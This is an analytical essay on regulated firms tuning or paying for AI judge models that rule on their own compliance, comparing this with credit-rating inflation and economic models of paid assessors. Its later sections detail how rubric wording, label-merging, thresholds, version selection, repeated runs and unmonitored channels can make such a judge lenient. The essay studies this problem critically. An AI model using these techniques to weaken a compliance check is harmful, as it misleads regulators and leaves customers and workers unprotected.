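# When Regulated Firms Pay for or Tune the Models That Judge Their Compliance

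## What a compliance-judging model is and who can shape its verdicts

A judge model is an AI model that reads a document, an action or a description of a system and returns a verdict on whether it complies with a rule. A brokerage firm might use one to check its draft advertising emails and social media posts. The model either passes each draft or flags it as a possible breach of the rule against misleading customers. The assessed firm is the company whose conduct or product is judged, and the assessor is the person, organisation or model that gives the verdict. Often the assessed firm trains the model, picks the assessor or pays for the assessment. The worry is that verdicts then become more lenient than the facts support, a problem known in credit ratings as rating inflation.

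Advertising by US brokers is a useful case because the rule still requires a human judge but may soon stop doing so. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body, requires a qualified supervisor at the firm to approve most written material for more than 25 retail customers before the firm uses it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting each firm decide, by written procedure, which kinds of material still need that approval. AI tools could do part of the reviewing if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. The firm would remain fully responsible for what it publishes, and under FINRA's *GenAI* guidance the ordinary duty to supervise covers AI tools like any others.

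FINRA staff found fault with 10 per cent of the 172,898 communications that firms had to file after first use between 2023 and 2025, even though the rule requires a firm's own supervisor to approve each one before filing. This gives a rough idea of how often outside reviewers disagree with in-house approval before any AI is involved, but the figure includes technical slips, so it doesn't measure deception.

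Legal scholars expect software to take over much compliance work. Compliance staff interpret rules, track changes to them, assess risks and write reports. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, considers most of this simpler and more routine than other legal work, and so well suited to language models. He predicts that the cost will fall so close to zero that lawmakers can ignore it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, also expect automation to reduce the cost, but by less, because physical tasks, steps that inherently need a person and legally required waiting periods will remain. Firms that sell AI systems have a further reason to automate because, according to Marino and Lane (2026) in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, these systems change so often that a manual assessment may be out of date by the time it ends.

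Ohm's forecast covers the cost of paperwork and the judgement that goes into it, but not the cost of doing what the rule demands, such as pulling an advertisement or redesigning a product. A cheap judge therefore lowers the cost of checking whether something complies, but not the cost of fixing it if it doesn't. Ohm also concedes that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and those rules give whoever builds the judge the most discretion.

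### How a judge model is built

Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by the Rules*, built a model that judges compliance with Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 and published the steps. The Act requires companies with revenues above AU$100 million to publish a yearly statement on what they do about forced labour and similar exploitation in their operations and supply chains. The model checks each sentence of a statement against nine reporting requirements and judges, for each requirement, whether the sentence supplies the required information.

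The training data came from *AIMS.au* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), which points out that the Act neither defines "relevant" information nor says how much of it is enough. After consulting the Attorney-General's Department, the team turned the Act's mandatory criteria into eleven questions with written instructions. The rubric, a list of what counts and what does not, was drawn from these questions and instructions. For example, the board itself must approve the statement. Approval by a committee does not count, and neither does the phrase "considered by the board". A company that says its risk is low gets credit only if it explains why. These written rules fix much of the judge's strictness before anyone trains a model.

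The next input is labelled examples, meaning past cases with the right answer attached. Bora and colleagues hired workers from a private annotation company, trained them on 20 statements that the research team had labelled itself, and obtained more than 800,000 labelled sentences from 5,731 statements. On the harder questions, two workers read each statement independently. Their choices overlapped closely on whether the company had described consulting the entities it controls (0.94, where 1 means identical choices) and much less on whether it had described steps to reduce risk (0.53). With that much disagreement, the builder has to choose a rule for combining the labels. For training, Bora and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if either worker had marked it, because the workers' usual mistake was to overlook text. The reason is sound, but the rule tends to credit the company, and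 requiring both marks would have produced a stricter judge from the same readings. Other projects start from existing labels. In *FinGuard* (2026), which deals with financial violations in conversations with AI models, annotators check and correct those labels against a list of 35 kinds of violation.

Some examples must stay out of training so that they can be used to test the finished model. Bora and colleagues reserved 50 statements, labelled jointly by three experts, as a held-out test set. They also kept statements from related companies together, in either the training set or the test set, so that a model could not score well by recognising a near-copy of a statement it had trained on.

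Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Xu and colleagues began with a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, and gave it a sentence, the surrounding text and the rubric. The model wrote several answers, each with its reasoning and a final YES or NO, and every answer earned a reward made up of four parts with equal weight:

R = R_format + R_tags + R_label + R_rules

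The first two parts reward a tidy layout. R_label is 1 if the YES or NO matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_rules is a second model's score, between 0 and 1, for how faithfully the reasoning follows the rubric. The training procedure then makes higher-reward answers more likely, even when they are poor. In early runs, the model earned reward with extremely long, poor answers until the team raised the penalty for straying from the original model. Training took under two days of computing per requirement on no more than three graphics processors, which any company the Act covers could easily afford.

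Fine-tuning can reverse a model's verdict on the same text under the same rubric. One sentence in a bus company's statement called its risk of direct exposure to modern slavery low, given strong legislation and guidance. Before fine-tuning, the model answered NO, citing the lack of a clear explanation for the low risk. Afterwards it answered YES, which matched the label. A reader might well agree with the untuned model, since strong legislation is a weak reason to call the risk low. In borderline cases like this one, the verdict depends on the labels. The overall effect of fine-tuning can also be large. When Bora and colleagues tested another small model, Llama 3.2, without tuning, it marked nearly every sentence as relevant. Fine-tuning raised its test score from 0.156 to 0.694 out of 1.

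Many judge models return a score, and their builder chooses the threshold above which the model flags a case as a possible violation. A higher threshold means fewer flags. Xu and colleagues' judge answers only YES or NO, with no threshold to adjust. How likely it is to answer YES depends on its training, including the mix of examples. Fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences in the data satisfy the approval requirement, and the team discarded negative examples until there were as many positive examples as negative ones.

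After the model gives its verdict, someone has to review the flagged cases. In Xu and colleagues' design, a human reviewer reads the reasoning for each requirement and makes the final decision. Arroyave, commenting on FINRA's proposal, wants ambiguous, slang-heavy or context-dependent messages to go to a qualified person by default. Inside a firm, a flagged advertisement would typically go to a compliance officer, who releases it, changes it or drops it. Advertisements that pass go out, and nobody reads them a second time unless the firm samples them.

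### False passes and false alarms

A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false pass is a real violation that the assessor clears, and a false alarm is a compliant case that the assessor flags. Xu and colleagues report an error of each kind, at the level of single sentences, from bus company disclosures. Their judge accepted a sentence about approval by the boards of three reporting entities where the reference answer was no, apparently because it skipped the conditions for joint statements. It also rejected the fragment "The Board of", where the reference answer was yes and faulty text extraction had cut the sentence short. (Both Xu and colleagues and Marino and Lane use "false positive" for a missed violation, since a positive result in their systems means compliance. In fraud detection the same term usually means the opposite, hence the plainer names.)

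A false alarm mostly harms the assessed firm. Staff spend time on it, the campaign is delayed, and a product team may make unnecessary repairs, which Marino and Lane warn could even put compliance at risk. Delay alone can be expensive. Firms may not use certain fund advertisements until FINRA staff have reviewed them, and in 2025 reviews before first use took 17 business days on average.

A false pass first harms the people the rule protects, such as a customer who buys because of a misleading advertisement or a supply-chain worker whose situation the company downplays in its statement. The firm loses money only if someone finds out. If it would then owe $1 million in penalties and repayments, and the chance of discovery is one in fifty, its expected cost is $20,000, however much its customers lost. Marino and Lane treat false passes as worse than false alarms and give priority to keeping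 their rate low. A firm that counts only its own costs could rationally reverse that order, even if everyone in its compliance department is honest.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the in-house judge. The firm tunes the model, runs it and acts on the verdicts, and no outsider has to accept them. A broker that screened its own advertisements under FINRA's proposal would be using an in-house judge. Marino and Lane sketch a fully automated version for AI products, in which an "Inspector" checks the system and a "Mechanic" repairs the faults it finds, repeating until the Inspector finds none. A lenient Inspector therefore leads to fewer repairs, and no later step catches the faults it missed. The firm controls the rubric, the labels, the threshold and the timing of any retraining, but it is constrained by its liability for violations the model misses.

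The verdict matters more when a regulator accepts a judging model that the firm has tuned. Bank supervisors have long accepted internal models, which are risk models that banks build themselves, for setting the banks' required capital. O'Keefe and Frazier raise a similar possibility for compliance AI, whose proper use could count as evidence of compliance. Any rule that gives a legal benefit to whoever holds a favourable verdict creates what researchers who study ratings call regulatory reliance. The regulator gains some say over the model when approving it, but the firm still knows far more about the training data and about what happened to the model after approval.

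A firm may instead hire an outside assessor, such as an auditor, a testing company or a vendor whose model reads the material. The firm can then no longer edit the rubric or the labels directly, but it can still influence the verdict through its choice of assessor, the fee, the prospect of renewal and the information it hands over. An assessor that never sees the damaging facts will pass a system that ought to fail, a risk that Marino and Lane stress for their Inspector. The firm can also collect opinions from several assessors and show only the most favourable, a practice called rating shopping.

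### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have the longest record of any assessors in this position. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's studies the issuer of a bond (the borrower, usually a company or a government) and publishes a grade for how likely it is to repay. Standard & Poor's scale runs from AAA down to D for default. Under issuer-pays, the issuer pays the agency to rate its debt, and the public can generally see the grade for free. Under investor-pays, the people who use the ratings pay for them, typically by subscription. An issuer wants a high grade, which lowers the interest it must offer, whereas an investor deciding what to buy wants an accurate one.

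The same four roles appear in each of the arrangements for judging compliance, though one party sometimes fills two of them.

| Arrangement | Issuer: faces the verdict | Agency: gives the verdict | Investor: relies on the verdict | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond rating under issuer-pays | Borrower | Rating agency, for a fee from the borrower | Bond buyer | May write ratings into its rules |
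| In-house judge | Firm | The firm's own model | Customers, workers, the public | Samples the results or reacts to complaints |
| Judge that a regulator accepts | Firm | The firm's own model | The regulator, and the public behind it | Approves the model, then relies on it |
| Paid outside assessor | Firm | Auditor, testing company or vendor's model | Buyers, users, sometimes the regulator | May require or reward a favourable verdict |

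The paid outside assessor most closely matches an issuer-pays rating agency, because the firm being judged pays for the judgment. A firm that uses an in-house judge is like a borrower grading its own bonds. Bond buyers would ignore such a grade, and a regulator is free to ignore the firm's verdict too, though less so once it has accepted the model. The comparison is weakest for investors. A bond buyer can read a rating, doubt it and ask for a higher return, while a worker in a supplier's factory has probably never heard of the statement that a judge model approved.

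The counterpart to investor-pays is a judge that the regulator or some other user of the verdicts pays for and runs. Marino and Lane mention this possibility for their Inspector, but note that an outsider may not get enough information about the system to say exactly what needs fixing. Xu and colleagues designed their judge for users of the verdicts, to help human reviewers check what companies file. They have also released the code, so a company could train its own copy, run it on a draft statement and rewrite the draft until every requirement earned a YES. The company's copy could use the same rubric, but the company would decide when to retrain it and on which labels.

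## Economic models of assessors paid by those they assess

Economists have studied paid assessors for decades, often with credit ratings in mind. In their models, they specify the players, the order in which they move and what each one knows, then work out what happens if everyone acts in their own interest. These models show which conditions produce rating inflation, but they don't measure how common it is. Anyone applying a lesson from bond ratings to judge models has to check that the same conditions hold.

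### Shopping among honest assessors

Published assessments can be too favourable even if every assessor reports its findings truthfully. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), as summarised in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), explain rating inflation this way. In the simplest version, a bond issuer collects ratings from several agencies, each of which measures the bond's quality with some random error and reports the result. The issuer publishes the most favourable rating, and naive investors read it as if it were the only one the issuer had requested.

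If assessors' errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, a single opinion is right on average, but the highest of two is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the highest of three by 0.85 and the highest of ten by 1.54. For example, a product might deserve 60 points out of 100 when the pass mark is 75 and assessors' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

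| Opinions collected | Average of the best score | Chance that at least one reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 19% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 50% |

So a product that an honest assessor would nearly always fail has an even chance of passing with at least one of ten. The gain from shopping around grows with the disagreement among assessors. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the best of ten scores would average 63.1 and a pass would be almost impossible. This is why Skreta and Veldkamp expect more shopping where ratings are less precise. Vague rules should have the same effect. A company looking for a lenient assessor would have the best chance on a requirement that divided Bora and colleagues' annotators, such as the requirement to describe steps to reduce risk.

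Firms also gain less from shopping when assessors' errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the error that all assessors share doesn't help a firm choose between them. At a correlation of 0.75, a firm gains half as much as it would if the errors were independent.

The result depends on investors being unable to correct for the bias. An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies, and how noisy their ratings were, could subtract 0.85 standard deviations and be right on average. But bond investors usually didn't know how many agencies the issuer had asked. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, conceded in 2008 that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", and added that the market doesn't know which agencies looked at a deal and failed to get the job. Publishing every opinion would remove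 the bias, and the average of ten honest opinions would be a better estimate than any one of them.

### The fee against the reputation

Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption of honesty. Their model has an issuer, a rating agency and many investors. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take every rating at face value. The investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults and a bad one defaults with probability p.

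The agency first posts its fee. It then receives a private signal about the investment, which is correct with probability e, and drafts a report. The issuer reads the draft and decides whether to buy and publish it, then sets a price for the investment. Investors see the price and the rating, if there is one, and decide how much to buy. Finally, the investment pays off or defaults. The issuer never buys a bad report, because it would put investors off, so the agency earns its fee only when it reports "good".

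An agency that has seen a bad signal therefore has to choose between losing the fee and lying. It inflates when

fee > e × p × future income lost if exposed

The agency is exposed only if the investment is bad, as the signal indicated (probability e), and then defaults (probability p), so the chance of exposure is e × p. Suppose the fee is $1 million, future income is $50 million, the signal is right 90 per cent of the time and bad investments default 10 per cent of the time. The chance of exposure is then 9 per cent and the expected loss is $4.5 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. If good times reduce the default rate of bad investments to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $450,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency lies.

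Booms also change the left side of the inequality. When an agency rates everything "good", sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and don't buy at the inflated price. The agency can therefore charge only for the extra money that trusting investors bring in, and Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, when careful checking seems less worthwhile. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation changes with competition for analysts and expectations about the future. A large or regular client increases the temptation to inflate ratings in booms and busts alike, since more income depends on keeping that client happy. In Bolton and colleagues' model with a single agency, better analysis has no clear effect on this temptation, because it makes a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, which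 raises the fee, but also makes a lie easier to expose.

So far, the agency's future income has been an assumed number. Bolton and colleagues also work out a two-period version, in which the agency's reputation is worth whatever it can earn in the second period. The agency always inflates ratings in the second period because it has no later income to protect. By lying in the first period, it therefore risks only the chance to lie for the same fee in the second. The fee cancels out, so the agency is honest in the first period only if the second counts for more than 1/(e × p) times as much as the first. When the chance of exposure, e × p, is 9 per cent, that means about eleven times as much. This is an extreme case, since real agencies don't know in advance which period will be their last, but it shows how heavily the claim "we have our reputation to protect" depends on the value of future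 income.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test that defence in a formal model of a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax with some probability, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. The agency may go through cycles, reporting accurately until investors trust it and then collecting fees for inflated ratings. If Mathis and colleagues are right, a spotless record is rather weak evidence of what a paid assessor will do next.

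Cole and Cooley disagree, arguing in *Rating Agencies* that in equilibrium reputation does ensure that ratings reflect sound assessments. They accept that some distortion remains because buyers can hide ratings, but they blame the use of ratings in regulation rather than payment by issuers. The disagreement is hard to settle by theory alone because it depends on how soon a dishonest agency is exposed and how much business it then loses. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, though they admit that this is difficult in practice. An agency that could pass off lies as mistakes would have less to fear than the inequality suggests.

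An assessor can have an incentive to inflate its verdicts even if it doesn't charge for them. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a trading platform that publishes a good or bad reputation for each seller. Buyers use these reputations to decide whom to trust. Sellers can either deliver the goods or keep the money without delivering, and over time they adapt toward whichever is more profitable. Because the platform takes a commission on sales and buyers are more likely to buy from sellers they trust, it has an incentive to inflate reputations.

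### Competition and payment in advance

In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition between rating agencies could make inflated ratings more or less likely. It reduces the fee an agency can earn by inflating, because a second good report adds less than the first, but it probably also reduces the future income the agency risks by doing so. Competition also lets the issuer shop for ratings. An issuer with one honest agency can only hide a bad report, but if two honest agencies disagree, it can hide the bad report and publish the good one. Trusting investors, who never learn of the disagreement, then overpay.

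Bolton and colleagues compare the outcomes by total surplus, the combined gains of investors, issuer and agencies. One honest agency does better than two, provided there are enough trusting investors to make it worthwhile for the issuer to shop for ratings. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, and an agency that inflates is worse than no agency. The best arrangement they find is a regulated pair of agencies, with the issuer required to buy a rating from each. Neither agency then gains by inflating its rating, and investors see both ratings. In this model, the damage comes from the issuer's freedom to choose between ratings, and more competition alone would only increase that freedom. Competition may also lead agencies to loosen their standards to match a lenient rival. Researchers have looked for this pattern, known as rating catering, in the ratings of mortgage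 securities before 2008.

Another remedy is to make issuers pay before the agency does its initial analysis, as the three largest rating agencies agreed to do in a 2008 deal with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, since it keeps the fee whatever it reports. An issuer could still hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to disclose every rating an issuer has paid for.

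A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict removes one bad incentive, but careful analysis is expensive, and an agency that has already been paid may not bother with it. If nobody could observe its effort, the agency would choose the least precise signal available, which in the model is no better than a coin toss. An issuer who foresaw this wouldn't hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the agencies' methods as well.

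### When the law rewards a good rating

In the models discussed so far, ratings are inflated only if somebody is fooled. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, shows that inflation can persist even when investors understand exactly what the agency is doing, because regulations rely on ratings. As they explained in a summary of the paper (2010), regulations use ratings to restrict which bonds pension funds and money market funds may hold, so a AAA rating is valuable even if it carries no information about risk.

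In the model, the agency decides how much information to acquire and which issues to label. Issuers then choose whether to buy the label, and investors, who know the agency's practices, decide how much to pay for the bonds. That price reflects both the information in the label and the legal benefit of holding a labeled bond.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a rating agency earns more by being careless. The agency can rate 100 bond issues, half of them sound, and investigating each one properly costs $20,000. A label certifying that an issue is sound saves a sound issuer $200,000 in interest if investors believe it. The law also gives every labelled issue a benefit worth B dollars, and the agency can charge issuers the label's full value. A careful agency labels only the 50 sound issues and earns 50 × ($200,000 + B) minus $2 million for investigations, or $8 million +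 50B. A careless agency labels all 100 without investigating. Investors realize this, so the label no longer saves issuers any interest, but issuers still buy it for the legal benefit and the agency earns 100B. The careless agency therefore earns more once B exceeds $160,000.

In the full model, Opp and colleagues find that favouring highly rated securities always increases their volume but can make ratings either more or less informative. A modest legal benefit need not ruin ratings, but if the benefit is large enough, the agency profits more from selling access to it than from gathering information. This result assumes that the regulator attaches the benefit to the label regardless of how well the label predicts default. Withdrawing the benefit from labels with a poor record would weaken the incentive to sell uninformative ratings, although the regulator would have to wait for that record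 to accumulate.

### What certifiers reveal, and who should pay them

An honest assessor can still tell the public very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studies a certifier that can learn the exact quality of a seller's product. The certifier first announces a fee and a rule for how much it will disclose. The seller then decides whether to apply, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

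To see why, suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that the certifier approves everything. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless and offer nothing for it. A certified product sells for 50, the average. Every seller will therefore pay almost 50 for a certificate that conveys nothing, and the certifier keeps nearly all the gains. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that only the absence of a certificate is informative in Lizzeri's equilibrium. They attribute the result to his assumptions that trade would be efficient without a certifier and that the certifier can't charge different prices for different certificates.

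Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, which seems to contradict Bolton and colleagues. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agencies make no such commitment, some investors are naive, and the issuer can suppress a report it dislikes. Competition seems to help when assessors compete over how much to reveal and readers notice what is missing.

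The structure of fees matters for Cuomo's reform. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier restricted to a flat fee can earn as much as before by changing its disclosure rule. In a simple example, half of products are worth 0 and half are worth 100, and sellers can get nothing without a certificate. If fees can depend on the certificate, the certifier can reveal each product's value, charge 100 for a good certificate and nothing for a bad one, and earn 50 on average. With a flat fee of 50, sellers of worthless products would not pay to have them exposed, so the certifier gives every product the same certificate. Buyers value a certified product at 50, and the certifier again earns 50. Profits and trade are unchanged, but buyers no longer learn which products are worthless.

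Pollrich and Strausz assume that the certifier neither lies nor skimps on effort, problems that flat fees are meant to cure or may cause. Their result also doesn't hold if the certifier can't adjust its disclosure rule. A rule about fees should therefore probably come with a rule about what the certificate must reveal, or the certifier may merge its grades.

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) model a seller who doesn't know a product's quality beforehand, can choose and pay for a test, and can decide whether to disclose the result. They expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such a market and argue that a public planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. The seller's position is close to that of a firm that doesn't yet know whether its system complies and is looking for an evaluation to commission.

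Stahl and Strausz conclude that the seller should pay, which may surprise critics of issuer-pays. In their model, the certifier sets its price, and then the seller learns the product's quality and sets the product's price. Next, either the seller or the buyer, depending on the version of the model, decides whether to pay for a certificate. Finally, the buyer decides whether to buy the product.

Suppose a good product is worth 100 and costs 70 to make, and a poor one is worth 20 and costs nothing. If the two are equally common, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60, and makers of good products leave the market. When sellers can pay for certification, a good seller will pay up to 30 to prove its quality and sell at 100. A poor seller won't, because the certificate would reveal that its product is poor. Buyers can then infer that an uncertified product is poor, so only the good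 seller has to buy a certificate.

When buyers pay for certification, they learn nothing unless they order a check. Low-quality sellers sometimes charge the same high price as high-quality ones, and buyers check some of the time. The certifier sets its price to keep buyers unsure about quality, because that is when they order the most checks. Stahl and Strausz make one exception relevant to regulators, which is that buyer certification can be better for society if someone subsidises it so that buyers pay less for a check than it costs to carry out.

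This argument for issuer-pays depends on the assumption that the certifier publicly reveals the truth whoever pays. Stahl and Strausz call manipulation a primary concern but deliberately set it aside. They observe that a seller with a low-quality product would want to bribe the certifier whichever side ordered the certificate, so switching to investor-pays wouldn't by itself remove the threat. But this doesn't show that issuer-pays is safe when the hope of repeat business can sway the certifier's verdict. The record of bond ratings after issuers began to pay bears directly on that question.

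### Which assumptions hold for a judge model

A hired outside assessor fits these models fairly well, since it earns a fee and has a reputation to lose. Mathis and colleagues' condition suggests that it matters how much of the assessor's income comes from the kind of assessment in question. A general testing company that also certifies lifts and toys has other business to protect, whereas a young company that depends on contracts with a few AI developers has little, so concern for its reputation is a weaker check on it, however sincere its staff.

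An in-house judge has no outside clients, so it has no reputation as an assessor to lose. The firm weighs its profit from going ahead against its expected penalty. It would gain from clearing the misleading advertisement in the earlier example if the advertisement earned more than its expected cost of $20,000. The firm resembles Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's platform more than a rating agency, because it earns money when the transaction goes through. It has a reputation with customers, but they can hardly punish it for a lenient compliance model they have never heard of. Lawmakers can at least raise the firm's penalty directly, whereas they can't directly raise a rating agency's future income.

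Exposure may also be less likely when a firm tunes the model that judges it. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the rating agency sees a bad signal but publishes a good report, and investors punish it for the mismatch. A compliance model tuned to be lenient returns a pass and leaves no contrary finding in the firm's files, so a false pass that comes to light looks like an honest error, which those investors forgive. But an outsider with a saved copy of the compliance model can run it again on new cases, which nobody can do with an analyst's judgment from 2006. Whether tuning makes exposure less likely therefore depends a good deal on whether the firm must keep old versions and let others test them.

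A firm that runs its own judge can get further opinions with almost no money or effort by asking again, rewording the instructions or trying another model. A hundred attempts take little more effort than three. If their errors were independent, the best of 100 would be too high by 2.5 standard deviations. Repeated runs of one model are far from independent, though, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would fall to about 0.8, slightly less than a firm would gain from three independent assessors. Trying different models, or differently trained versions of one, should therefore gain more than repeatedly asking the same one. The firm can also hide unwanted opinions more easily, since a discarded run of an in-house model may leave no trace outside the firm, whereas a rating agency that loses a job knows that it gave an opinion.

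The firm can also change what it submits. Bolton and colleagues describe a similar step for bonds backed by pools of loans, where an issuer that gets a bad rating keeps the riskiest part and improves the rest just enough to earn a good one. In their model this is pure waste, and trusting investors bear the entire loss. Redrafting an advertisement until the judge passes it isn't necessarily as bad, because the final draft complies if the judge applies the rule correctly. It becomes a problem when the firm finds wording that the judge passes but a customer would still find misleading.

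Stahl and Strausz's case for letting the seller pay applies poorly to in-house compliance judges. It requires outsiders to notice a missing certificate and infer that quality is low, but the public doesn't see which drafts an in-house judge has examined, let alone which ones it flagged.

The problem of regulatory reliance also applies to firms that judge themselves. The legal credit that O'Keefe and Frazier suggest for using compliance AI is the kind of benefit that Opp and colleagues study. In the example with 100 bond issues, careless labelling was profitable only if the benefit exceeded $160,000, because a careless agency gave up the money that investors would pay for real information. A firm that judges itself sells no information, so it has no such income to lose. If the regulator accepted the model's verdicts without testing the model, even a small legal benefit would give the firm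 a reason to prefer a model that finds it compliant.

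## How a firm's tuning choices can make its own judge lenient

A compliance model can become lenient without anyone falsifying a verdict. Building and maintaining the model requires many small decisions, often with no clearly right answer, and the firm's interest can influence each one.

### Where the firm's interest enters

The first tuning choice is how to label the examples. Almost anyone would label an easy case the same way, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that ambiguous criteria or principled disagreement can leave an item with several "correct" ratings. Nobody can then show that a lenient label is wrong. An experiment with expert witnesses suggests that paid labellers lean towards whoever pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score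 the same offenders' files for risk, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, although everyone used the same well-researched scoring instruments. The psychologist Daniel Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively. The effect may differ in size in a compliance department, but a clear rubric evidently doesn't prevent it.

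A rubric's content can matter more than the choice of model. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had AI judges grade security reports, some with planted flaws. Changing the rubric moved the share of sound reports that passed from 2 to 100 per cent, while changing the judge model usually moved it by a few points. Leniency came from what the rubric left out. When the researchers asked for an overall verdict without a checklist, one model passed every report that had missed a real security problem.

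Softer policy wording can also make a judge more lenient. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five judge models a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Both covered the same risks, but the lenient version used phrases such as "should avoid" instead of "must not". Between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. The sample deliberately overrepresented ambiguous cases, so verdicts on a firm's ordinary workload would probably change less often.

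A rubric also has to specify how the judge should treat missing evidence. *CTRAG* (2026) describes a system that checks company documents against a list of required controls. The model first sorted each control into compliant, non-compliant or "no evidence". It missed many failures because it had labelled them "no evidence", so *CTRAG* then counted that category as non-compliant. In the best configuration, the system caught 55 per cent of non-compliant cases before the change and 85 per cent of the enlarged category after it. A firm that preferred fewer flags could instead count missing evidence as a pass.

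Someone must then decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one false pass. *REFINE* (2026), a system for sorting cybersecurity alerts, maximises accuracy only on condition that it misses no real threat, because a missed threat leaves an intruder at work while a false alarm stays in the queue. The threshold sets this trade-off, and a common summary score can hide it. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a system that looks for legal obligations that a bank's policies fail to cover. The system missed 20 per cent of complete gaps at one threshold and 9 per cent at another. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of gaps caught, was 81.5 at the first and 81.0 at the second. A bank that quoted only F1 could present the first setting as slightly better, although it missed more than twice as many complete gaps.

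Training usually produces several versions of a model, and the firm picks one. A version with 10 false passes and 45 false alarms is as accurate as one with 40 false passes and 15 false alarms, but the second, more lenient version gives staff far less work because they have fewer false alarms to review. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) warns that choosing among similarly good models lets a developer meet a regulator's metric without following the principle behind it, and that this can happen unintentionally. With enough versions to choose from, a firm can get a lenient judge without training any of them to be lenient, just as an issuer can get a favourable rating by shopping among honest rating agencies.

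Finally, the firm decides which cases reach the judge. Suppose 30 of the firm's 100 violations occur in a chat channel it doesn't monitor. A judge that catches 90 per cent of the violations it reviews will catch 63 of the other 70. In total, 37 violations go undetected, although the judge's measured catch rate is still 90 per cent.

### An illustration with 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a firm runs 1,000 cases through its judge, and 100 of them are violations. Before retuning, the judge catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 compliant cases. After retuning, it catches 60 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the compliant cases.

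| | First judge | Retuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 90 | 60 |
| False passes | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 45 | 9 |
| Total flags | 135 | 69 |
| Share of flags that are real violations | 67% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy rises even though false passes quadruple, because compliant cases outnumber violations nine to one, so a small improvement on the compliant cases outweighs a large deterioration on the violations. A judge that passed everything would be 90 per cent accurate. With these error rates, the retuned judge is more accurate than the first only if violations make up less than about 12 per cent of cases. On a test set that was half violations, the retuned judge would be 79.5 per cent accurate and the first judge 92.5 per cent.

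Staff who see only the flags would have good reason to welcome the change, because they have half as many to review and a larger share of them are correct.

### When loosening pays

The retuned judge raises 66 fewer flags. If each flag costs the firm c in staff time and delay, the firm saves 66c. It also lets through 30 more violations. If q is the chance that someone discovers a missed violation and F is the resulting penalty, expected penalties rise by 30qF. Loosening therefore pays when

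66c > 30qF

With c = $500 and F = $50,000, the firm saves $33,000 and its expected penalties rise by $1.5 million × q, where q is the share of missed violations that come to light. The firm therefore gains if q is below 2.2 per cent, or about one in 45.

The firm saves $1,100 for each additional false pass. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the firm gains a net $18,000 per 1,000 cases. If each missed violation costs customers $10,000, they lose $300,000 on those same cases.

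The condition leaves out what the firm earns from the violations themselves. Thirty of the 66 flags it avoids were correct, and each would have forced it to change or drop something. If doing so would have cost another $2,000 each time, the break-even chance of discovery rises to 6.2 per cent. But a regulator that reopened old files after one discovery would raise both q and F, which could make loosening the judge unprofitable.

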